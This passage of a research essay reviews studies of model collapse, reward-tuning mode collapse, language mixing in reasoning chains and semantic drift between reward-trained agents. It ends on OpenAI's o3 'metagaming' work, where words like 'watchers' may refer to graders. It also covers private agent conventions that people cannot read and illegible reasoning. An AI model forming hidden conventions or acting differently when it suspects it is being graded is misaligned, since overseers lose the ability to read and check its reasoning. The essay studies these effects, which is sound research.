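In the first OPT-125m setting, each synthetic dataset replaced the data before it. Developers don't normally train models this way, since old web pages remain available after a new model comes out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation trains on the original data plus everything earlier models produced.

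The experiments used language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation. When the synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, error stayed level or fell for every architecture, size and sampling temperature tested. After three generations of accumulation, a 125-million-parameter model wrote a coherent story about a crab hiding a shell. After eight generations of replacement, a model of the same size wrote nonsense phrases such as "Grandma's possibilitant".

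Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the result. In a control, the purely synthetic datasets grew at the same rate. Models trained on them still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories matters. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories data, so the experiment shows that keeping the original data protects a model from drifting away from it, and shows little about what human text in particular contributes.

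The researchers explain the result with a chain of linear regressions, in which each model learns from noisy outputs of the one before. If d is the number of input dimensions, T the number of samples added per generation and σ² the variance of the noise, the test error after n generations is

replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. When the data accumulates instead, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds squared error in proportion to 1/i². The total therefore stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the first generation's with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation.

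In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. They also proved that if data accumulate, the expected variance of the refitted normal distribution settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times the original, where n is the number of samples per generation. With 100 samples per generation, this is about 98% of the original variance.

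Unlimited accumulation isn't quite realistic either, because training costs would grow without end, so Kazdan and colleagues also tried training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Models did worse than with full accumulation but better than when new data replaced old data, and their error usually levelled off. The number of human examples and their share of the mix both affected the result. Adding roughly 1,000 synthetic examples reduced error when there were 1,024 or fewer human examples, but when there were more, adding synthetic data almost always increased it.

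According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result is compatible with the bounds above, since error can stay bounded and still stop falling.

The most informative result on rare cases may come from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who also trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. When synthetic images replaced the earlier training data, the generated faces eventually became nearly identical. When synthetic images were added to the earlier data, the faces still varied along major dimensions such as gender, but no longer seemed to include minor details such as glasses and accessories. So a model that avoids outright collapse can continue to narrow, and its average error may barely change as a result.

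### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers looking at the same graph sometimes disagree about whether a model has collapsed. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. One graph showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The researchers who made the graph counted any increase in error as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error didn't keep growing.

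The definitions also differ in what they could reveal about categories. The last column of the table is an inference, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't discuss re-partitioning.

| Definition of model collapse | What it tracks | Change in categories it might indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase in error, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit (three definitions) | Average error on real data | Can't tell |
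| A change in scaling law | How error depends on the amount of data | Can't tell |
| Variance going to zero | Overall diversity | Usually narrowing |
| Disappearance of tail data | Rare cases | Usually narrowing |
| Disappearance or entanglement of modes | Clusters in the data | Narrowing if a cluster vanishes, perhaps re-partitioning if two merge |
| Appearance of hallucinated data | Output that the real data don't support | Degeneration or perhaps re-partitioning |

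By this count, four of the eight definitions concern average error or how it scales, so they don't identify which cases a model gets wrong. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the distance between the refitted normal distribution and the original grows without limit while the variance goes to zero. This looks like a result about lost tails but may not be one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts away from its original value, not because the variance shrinks. The model ends up repeating one example that may have been unusual in the original data.

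They also reclassify the OPT-125m result. On their reading of the 2023 version, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which they don't count as collapse in the sense of unbounded error, lost tails or entangled modes. They think the result counts as collapse only because of the strange new text the models produced. If they are right, the best-known language experiment on model collapse is weak evidence for tail loss, which is a problem for the conservative view. But the shift towards more probable text still looks like some narrowing, even though the experiment didn't directly measure which rare material was lost.

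Schaeffer and colleagues expect that catastrophic failure can be avoided but that "real tail data and modes will be lost" to an unknown extent. As far as they know, nobody had linked definitions of model collapse not based on average error to assumptions about how data accumulate. The reassuring results on accumulation mostly concern average error, so they don't establish that rare cases survive.

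### Later results on facts and style

A more recent experiment suggests that training on synthetic data can do more than make models forget rare cases. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on data that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. They tested each generation on 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions. The models stayed accurate at first, then gave wrong answers in the right format, and in the worst cases became incoherent. With purely synthetic data, entropy fell quickly and vocabulary narrowed. With 25% or 50% synthetic data, the models declined more slowly but still lost accuracy.

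The falling entropy and shrinking vocabulary look like narrowing, but the wrong answers don't fit the strict sense of the term, in which a model's response to a given case stays the same. A model that had only narrowed would rarely bring up an obscure religion but would still answer questions about it correctly. So these models had lost something besides the tendency to mention rare cases. Losing facts doesn't imply redrawing categories, because a model can be wrong about where a religion began and still apply the word "religion" to the same things.

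The decline also depended on the training text. Accuracy on world religions fell by 0.00837 per generation with general synthetic text and by 0.00054 with synthetic text about religion. This fits the idea that material disappears when training no longer covers it. However, this result comes from a workshop paper on one small model, and general text may have disrupted the model in other ways.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, describe a drift in almost the opposite direction. They trained eight open models, with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, on a shared pool of text the models had written. After each generation, they mixed a new pool and fine-tuned every model on it again from its original weights. When each model contributed equally, the frequency of 20 common function words, such as "the", "of" and "to", fell from 211 to 78 per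 thousand words in five generations.

These are the most common words in English, and simple resampling would put them at the least risk. The models didn't become repetitive either, since at least 94% of each model's four-word sequences were distinct, and vocabulary within a text became more varied. Each generation's text was harder to predict for GPT-2, an older model that Liu and Han used as an outside evaluator. Late in a passage, the models often produced strings of loosely related words.

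This is a change of style, possibly heading towards degeneration, and "loss of the tails" describes it poorly. The eight models also drifted in nearly the same direction, which random sampling error alone wouldn't explain, so something systematic in how the models write or learn must be pushing them. Filling a quarter or half of the pool with human text slowed the drift but didn't change its direction. The result isn't evidence of re-partitioning, because dropping "the" doesn't change what counts as a bird. But if training can shift style systematically, the mathematics of random sampling can't guarantee that it leaves the rules for sorting things into categories unchanged.

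### How reward tuning concentrates answers

Mode collapse arises without any chain of generations. Developers commonly tune a model to maximise a reward, such as a score that predicts which answers people will prefer, while penalising it for moving too far from a reference model. Let π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Tuning looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

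Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. The best achievable model is therefore π*. It takes the answers that the reference model already gives, multiplies the probability of each by e^(r(y)/β), and rescales.

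Tuning would not change the probabilities of the answers if they all earned the same reward, so mode collapse needs a reward that favours typical answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters create such a reward, because people tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They model this preference by adding α log π_ref(y) to the reward. Among equally good answers, the tuned probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β.

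Suppose α is twice β, so that the power is 3, and the reference model gives three equally good answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by this total gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so a mild preference has become a strong one. Something similar might explain the oaks in Parikh's census, though the census doesn't establish the cause.

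The three answers keep their order, and none of their probabilities reaches zero. In this idealised case, taking cube roots and rescaling would recover the original probabilities exactly. Sampling loss cannot be reversed this way because it removes an item permanently.

The two effects can reinforce each other when a tuned model generates training data. The chance that the third answer is missing from 20 samples is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, for the reference model and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, for the tuned model. The tuned model's reweighting is reversible, but it can leave a permanent gap in the next model's training data.

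The same formula gives a reason to think that categories survive tuning. If the reward only favours typical answers, tuning cubes the reference model's probabilities and rescales them, which makes the more probable answer even more probable and never reverses the order. If the reference model answers "Yes" to "Is a penguin a bird?" with probability 0.97, tuning raises this to 0.99997. In a more disputed case, if it calls a tomato a vegetable with probability 0.6, tuning raises this to 0.77.

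A different reward could make the model deny that penguins are birds, because the reference model already gives both "Yes" and "No" as answers and tuning can reweight them. The odds start at about 32 to 1 in favour of "Yes", and they reverse if the reward for "No" exceeds the reward for "Yes" by more than 3.5β. A category is therefore protected by the absence of a reward for sorting things differently, since limiting tuning to reweighting existing answers is not enough by itself.

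### Recovering missing answers with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues also proposed Verbalized Sampling, a way to recover the lost variety without retraining. A user asks for five jokes about coffee along with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In their creative-writing experiments, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, and it did not reduce factual accuracy or safety in their tests. More capable models tended to benefit more.

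Their explanation is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. The most typical joke is one particular joke, but a typical list of five jokes contains some variety, so the prompt works around the concentration without removing it.

This is probably the clearest evidence that a tuned model can retain cases it no longer produces by default. If tuning had erased the unusual answers, rewording the prompt could not have brought them back. Measuring the model's range by asking for one answer at a time would have greatly overestimated the loss.

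It is less clear what the result implies for categories, because a diversity score can rise whether a list of birds gains penguins and kiwis, which belong on it, or bats, which don't. Jokes and stories also make a poor test, because people disagree so much about what belongs in those categories that an odd member is hard to recognise as a mistake. The method would need a category whose boundaries people agree on, and someone would have to check each recovered example against them.

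### Whether reinforcement learning only reweights

A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, mostly concentrates a model's output on solutions it could already produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it does, after giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

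The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k, the number of attempts at each problem, was small. When k was large, the base models caught up and often overtook them. An invented example shows how training can make a model both more reliable and narrower. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model has only a 2.5% chance of solving the hard one.

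Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned high probability to most of the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's written solutions, did seem to add new ways of solving problems.

Critics have objected to both the training and the measure. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports training a model with much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. The model beat its base model even when both had many attempts, and it solved some problems that the base model never solved. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that a base model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only solutions whose reasoning was also correct, the base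 model's advantage disappeared.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as reweighting. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so in a literal sense training can only reweight. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a trillion to one in two, the formula for π* still applies, but nobody would have found that solution by sampling the base model. Failing at a problem 256 times also doesn't show that the probability was zero. It is more useful to ask how large the changes are, which seems to depend on how long the model trains and what it trains on. Results from the shorter training runs of early 2025 may not carry over to current models.

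Whether reward training gives a model new answers or only reweights old ones matters less for categories. A model can find a new proof while using "prime" exactly as mathematicians do. It could also change which things it calls "safe" by reweighting answers it already gave. Yue and colleagues' work supports the idea that reward training narrows a model's output, but it doesn't test whether the model still sorts things into categories by the same rules.

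### What these experiments leave untested

The other experiments could also miss a redrawn category, because they measure how often something appears, how well a model predicts text, or how accurately it answers. Average loss is especially insensitive to such a change. Suppose one token in a million depends on whether penguins are birds, and the probability a model assigns to the human answer falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Its loss on those tokens rises from about 0.01 to 4.6, but its average loss over all text rises by less than 0.000005. A loss curve that stays flat over many generations of accumulated data is therefore compatible with many such reversals.

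Several independent lines of evidence support the claim that rare cases are lost, although later results on facts and style show that other changes happen too. The claim that categories survive rests mainly on theory. Copying a consistent label doesn't alter it, and a reward for typical answers doesn't reverse a majority verdict. Both arguments are sound within their assumptions, so it is reasonable to expect by default that clear cases such as the penguin will keep their category. They apply much less to disputed cases, or to models that must generalise across the gaps that narrowing leaves in their data.

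Comparing answers to questions about category membership across model generations would test the conservative view directly. If the ninth OPT-125m model had never generated text about kiwis on its own but had still classified them as birds when asked, that result would have supported the view.

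## Whether language mixing in reasoning shows new categories or only new labels

Reasoning models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer. After reinforcement learning, some of them switch between human languages partway through, most often between English and Chinese. This language mixing is a very visible effect of training a model on its own samples, so it is an obvious place to look for redrawn categories. The switch may change only the labels, as when the model writes 至少 instead of "at least". But some categories differ between languages, so the switch could also introduce a different category.

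### Why outcome rewards leave the language open

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The company took a pre-trained model and, without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions, gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem. A response earned one reward if its answer was correct and another if it put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on the language of the reasoning.

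The training algorithm compares each response with the others to the same problem. If rᵢ is the reward for response i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and training makes responses with positive advantages more probable. Suppose 8 of the 16 responses mix languages and 6 of those are correct, compared with 4 of the 8 unmixed ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the mixed responses have an average advantage of about +0.26 and the unmixed ones −0.26. Training then makes mixing more common, whether or not the mixing had anything to do with the correct answers. If both kinds of response were equally accurate, the reward wouldn't favour either, and the language would be free to drift.

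R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought sometimes combined English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the pre-training text was mostly in those two languages. For the next model, R1, they began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

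They tested the effect of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language consistency stayed stable during training with the reward but declined without it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower. Restricting the model to one language might have lowered scores more if mixed reasoning relied heavily on categories that only the other language has, although the model could still describe such a category in a phrase.

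The language reward also penalizes mixing only lightly. A chain of thought with 5% foreign words loses 0.05 points, far less than it would lose for a wrong answer. When all 16 answers are correct, the accuracy rewards cancel out, and dividing by the small remaining standard deviation magnifies any difference in language. The pressure to use one language should therefore be weakest on problems that the model gets right only some of the time. This is an inference from the formula, but it may help explain why R1 still mixes languages.

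### Which stage of training triggers mixing

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li et al., 2025) used 500 mathematics problems, each in Chinese and English, to compare models at different stages of training. The table gives the share of Chinese problems on which each model switched languages at least once.

| Model | Latest stage of training | Problems with mixing |
|---|---|---|
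| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | The same, in a later release | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, no language reward | 10.9% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 27.1% |

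On the English versions, none of these models mixed languages on more than 0.6% of problems. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable answers triggers mixing, whereas tuning on human-approved text suppresses it. They call the conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. The DeepSeek figures don't fit it well either, since R1 mixed more than R1-Zero even though only R1 had a reward for language consistency. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most probable next token instead of sampling.

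They also followed one 1.5-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning. On English problems, the share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800, with one dip. They report that mixed responses consistently scored higher than unmixed ones, which would lead the algorithm to reinforce mixing, as in the example above. Their figures match this at the first four checkpoints, but at step 1,200 unmixed responses averaged 0.611 and mixed ones 0.555. Every share they report is a multiple of 1/64, so each checkpoint may be based on as few as 64 responses.

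### What a switch does to accuracy

To find out whether mixing itself helps, Li and colleagues blocked English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on 118 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers acknowledge that blocking tokens may do some harm of its own.

Their data on individual switches are more informative about categories. At many points in the model's reasoning, they blocked a switch, or sometimes forced one, and checked whether this changed the final answer from right to wrong or the reverse. By their counts for the 500 problems, the switch made no difference in about 80% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 10.5%, and did the reverse in 9.2%. Changing almost any word can change the rest of a long calculation, so if most switches just replaced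 a word with its translation, one would expect them to help roughly as often as they hurt. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* likewise found no real correlation between illegible reasoning and performance across responses to the same question.

Not every switch is arbitrary, though. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether a switch would help. Using it to allow, block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 on the exam questions, though these gains varied widely between random splits of the data.

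Even a reliable gain in accuracy wouldn't show that the model had switched to better categories. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, provide a test of this, although they designed it for another purpose. They gave models logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The rules of the puzzle define both terms, and a fixed list supplied their translations, so the categories were the same in every language. Yet when the puzzle was in Hindi, forcing three models to reason in the Latin alphabet raised their accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unconstrained reasoning. Reasoning in the Hindi script gave the worst results.

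Models probably reason better in English because they have seen more of it. This would also explain why they did best on English, French and Chinese puzzles when using each puzzle's own script, and why allowing both the Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one.

### Difficulty, subject and internal processing

Wang and colleagues also measured how much mixing occurs, across 15 languages and 18 school and university subjects. They used software to identify the language of each line of reasoning, then calculated the entropy of the identified languages. Because the software worked line by line, their figures mostly reflect longer switches and can miss a single foreign word.

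Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and it generally increased with the number of characters in the puzzle. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, the entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. The final answers were mostly in the language of the prompt.

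Training on R1's text, which is synthetic data, seems to have made other models mix languages more. On the puzzles, average entropy rose from 0.07 in the original Llama model to 0.23 in the one trained on R1's solutions, and two pairs of smaller models showed the same pattern.

Mixing was also more pronounced in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences, even though the subjects seemed about equally hard, judging by accuracy. Categories such as triangle and prime number are generally the same across languages, whereas those for kinship, emotion and colour vary more. If models switched languages mainly to get different categories, we would expect more mixing in the humanities. The pattern fits relabelling better, but technical writing contains so much English terminology that this is only weak evidence.

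To look for internal causes, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what token the model would predict if processing stopped at a given intermediate layer. For Hindi puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter model's intermediate layers mostly favoured tokens in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin tokens became more common both internally and in the written reasoning. For Hindi and Arabic puzzles in three models, the correlations between internal and written use of Latin tokens ranged from 0.72 to above 0.99, though over only seven levels of difficulty.

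Given this finding, visible mixing is a less reliable sign of imported categories. If a model processes a Hindi question partly through English, English categories could affect an answer that contains no English words. The logit lens experiment can't confirm this, because it recorded only the script of the predicted token and not what the model would apply the word to.

### Signs that inserted words are translations

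The words that models insert usually make sense as translations. Li and colleagues give examples of Chinese reasoning that switches to English for "Pythagorean identity" or "polynomial long division" and then continues the same calculation. Other switches follow a stock format, such as "Final Answer". In some cases, a model that is stuck changes language altogether, often without solving the problem.

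More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the coding model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, 34 times the 0.016% it reported for GPT-5. The foreign words were often coherent substitutions within English reasoning, which suggests relabelling. But they were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops, so some of the mixing may be a symptom of that deterioration. The 0.55% figure excludes any switches into languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as French.

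A spelling mistake suggests that the inserted words come from human writing. In a chain of thought, DeepSeek V3.2, a later model, wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The characters 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by sound can easily choose the wrong one. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people had typed in a hurry. There is no particular reason to expect human typing errors in a private code that arose during reinforcement learning.

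Such errors are rare, and they are evidence of where a phrase came from, but they don't establish what the model now applies it to. A word's use can change while its spelling stays the same, as some researchers think has happened to certain English words in chains of thought.

### When a switch brings in another language's categories

Li and colleagues describe one case where Chinese and English seem to divide things differently. A Chinese chain of thought used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. One Chinese alternative, 无意义, can also describe a pointless effort, and another, 未定义, may suggest that a definition is still possible. The English word is therefore more precise, and it takes one token where each alternative takes two. All three terms would have applied to the same expression here, so the switch didn't change how the model classified anything.

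A switch could matter more for colour, as with the two Russian blues, *goluboy* (light) and *siniy* (dark). Let L be the language in which a model reasons about a question. Its overall sorting is then an average over languages:

p(c | x) = Σ_L p(L) · p(c | x, L)

Suppose someone asks a model in English whether a light blue and a dark blue paint are the same basic colour, and the model says yes 95% of the time when it reasons in English but only 10% when it reasons in Russian. If reinforcement learning raises the share of Russian reasoning from 1% to 30%, the overall probability of "yes" falls from 94% to about 70%. The model's answers to English speakers have changed, which is re-partitioning to some degree, although it still sorts colours the same way within each language.

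Such a change would preserve human-relative naturalness, because Russian speakers already sort colours this way. A model that mixes the two vocabularies can also keep to human categories. If it wrote *goluboy* for light blues and "blue" for the others, its "blue" would be narrower than an English speaker's but would match the Russian *siniy*.

On present evidence, most language mixing is probably relabelling, with some degeneration and perhaps an occasional borrowed human category. This conclusion rests on how often models switch languages, how accurate they are and whether the inserted words make sense in context, since neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested what those words apply to. It would have to change if a model consistently used a mixed-in word for a set that no human language names, and people shown the same samples sorted new ones differently from the model. For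 example, the model might apply *goluboy* to light blues and pale yellows but not to the greens between them, and extend the word in the same way to new paint samples, while people did not. Both conditions would have to be met.

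## The view that reward training gives words new meanings

A model can also keep writing English while its words come to refer to different things, which is called semantic drift. On one view, this is the normal result of rewarding a model for completing a task while leaving it free to choose its words. Semantic drift is harder to notice than a switch from English to Chinese, because a word such as "child" or "tree" looks the same on the page whatever the model applies it to.

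The earlier evidence dates from 2019 and 2020, when researchers rewarded pairs of small networks for cooperating through English and the networks began to use some English words differently. Since 2025, researchers have reported similar changes in the chains of thought of large reasoning models, where it is much harder to check what a word refers to.

### Translating through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, linked two translation models. Agent A translated French into English, and agent B translated A's English into German. Each first learned from human translations of TED talks. They then trained together on image captions, with a reward for A that depended only on how well B could produce the correct German:

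reward = log p_B(correct German caption | A's English message)

This reward did not require good English. But the dataset contained a human English caption for each picture, so the researchers could measure how far A's messages had moved from ordinary usage. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
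| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only B trains | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both train, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both train, with an added reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both train, with added rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With only the task reward, the German improved by 8 points and the English fell by 15. The drift didn't make the agents good at the task, though. When A's English stayed fixed, B still achieved about three quarters of the improvement in German, and among runs that trained both agents, those with better English also had better German.

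The reward for fluency came from a separate language model, which scored how probable each message was as English. This helped a lot but didn't ensure that messages kept their ordinary meaning. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which the intended message is two elephants and a lion, but the agent sends "democracy is a political system". The sentence is fluent, and it would earn the full task reward if B had learned what the agent used it to mean. They therefore added a reward for how well the message matched the picture, as scored by an image-retrieval model. The picture reward raised the English score from 23.60 to 24.75 even when the language model had trained on three text collections instead of one.

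In one run without these extra rewards, A started writing "punk" for "child", and did so in 15 of the 35 development examples whose human caption contained "child". No training text connected the two words, so the agents must have learned the new use while training together. B correctly translated A's "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" as "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen" (a child sitting on a rock).

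This is probably relabelling, because the group of children got from French to German intact under an odd English name. Lee and colleagues call it "token flipping" and don't discuss categories. It would be more than relabelling if A also used "punk" for actual punks, since one word would then cover two groups. Counting only captions about children can't rule that out. In another message, A described an old man in a black jacket as "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated several more times. B still wrote "mann", but that could have come from "old" and from what captions usually describe, so degeneration describes this case better.

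### Conventions between a speaker and its partner

Translation agents have to convey a whole sentence, but in the game in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker only had to say enough for a listener to pick the right one of two pictures. Guessing would therefore succeed half the time. The pictures were clip-art scenes of two children called Mike and Jenny. Most of the speakers started from a model that had learned to write captions from human examples. The researchers tested each speaker with the listener it had trained with, and then with people.

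| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training, no penalty for drift | 82% | 62% |
| Reward training with a penalty for drift | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning model fixed, reward trains only the choice of caption | 92% | 81% |
| No human captions, reward only | 98% | 50% |

Reward training without a penalty made the speaker slightly more successful with its partner but much less successful with people. Much of the change was a loss of grammar, and one message degenerated into repetitions of "camping".

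The speaker that only learned to choose captions occasionally used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". It drew 20 captions from the captioning model and used a small second component to choose between them. The reward trained only the second component, so what the captioning model had learned about trees and ground did not change. The system's use of the word could change purely because it now selected captions that used the word wrongly. The second component had its own representation of words and may have come to associate "tree" with the ground, but this would be easy to misread as a change in the captioning model. Lazaridou and colleagues describe examples of the error but don't report how often it occurred, so it may also have been just a recurrent mistake.

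They then had the speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so that every message was fluent and true. Still, as they let the reward train more parts of the two networks, success with the partner rose from 88% to 96% while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one trial the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the partner picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the two networks had a private convention by which the sentence meant something narrower, for example that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target picture had darker pixels.

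After seeing a few examples, people would readily pick out scenes in which Mike has a yellow hat, but not scenes in which he has a hat and the average pixel is darker than in some other picture. They could still follow the pixel rule if someone explained it. If the convention was about pixels, this would be re-partitioning of the kind that threatens human-relative naturalness, and no fluency check or fact check would have found it. But both rules are guesses about a single trial, and the researchers didn't test what else the pair would use the sentence for.

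### A remedy that uses the model's own text

*Seeded iterated learning* is meant to keep the benefits of the reward without the drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task for a while. The teacher then writes a set of messages, and the student is trained to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The improved student is copied to make the next teacher. The sender kept at the end is a student, so it never trains on the reward directly, and a short imitation stage tends to pass on the regular parts of the teacher's language but not its quirks.

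They first tried this in a toy game with an artificial language. Each object had five properties with five possible values each, making 3,125 objects, and each of the 25 values had its own word. A sender named an object's values and a receiver had to reconstruct the object. The sender's word choice and the receiver's reconstruction both began at about 65% accuracy. Ordinary reward training improved both, but reconstruction ended up more accurate than word choice, so the receiver was reconstructing some objects correctly from the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning did better on both measures.

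The correct meaning of every word in this game is known, so the game allows an exact test for relabelling. If the agents had only relabelled the values, they would have shuffled the 25 words but kept one for each value. Agents that started without the artificial language instead used the same word for several values. Their receivers still reconstructed objects nearly as well as those of the ordinary reward-trained agents, so the agents must have distinguished the values by the combination or order of the words. Anyone who studied each word separately would have wrongly concluded that the agents had merged values they could tell apart.

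Lu and colleagues also used Lee and colleagues' translation game, with a slightly different training method. Reward training alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. With seeded iterated learning, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score did not change. When the researchers stopped the imitation stages after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with the reward alone, the English score dropped sharply. The reward therefore produces drift in this game whenever nothing opposes it, so the drift is not due to a bad start.

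The remedy trains models on synthetic data, so in these experiments the reward changed the words' meanings, and a model's own text helped to preserve them. However, a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the method left models worse at predicting human translations than a simpler one that mixes human text into reward training. The simpler method preserved English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly failed, at around the point where the reward and the human text began to push the model's weights in opposite directions. Using human text to train the teachers gave the best English score.

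It is unclear how much of this carries over to current models. Lee and colleagues' agents were recurrent networks with one layer of 256 units, and they learned English from a modest collection of talks. A large language model has seen the word "child" in far more contexts, so its use of the word should be harder to change. But a chain of thought shares the feature that allowed the agents to drift. The same network writes and reads it, so the writer and reader adapt together, and no one else has to understand the message for the model to earn its reward.

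### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood" in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for this kind of drift in o3, one of the company's reasoning models. They compared saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. At each checkpoint the model worked through invented scenarios, such as an impossible coding task or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A word like "watchers" could refer to someone in the scenario or to something outside it, such as whatever was grading the model's answer.

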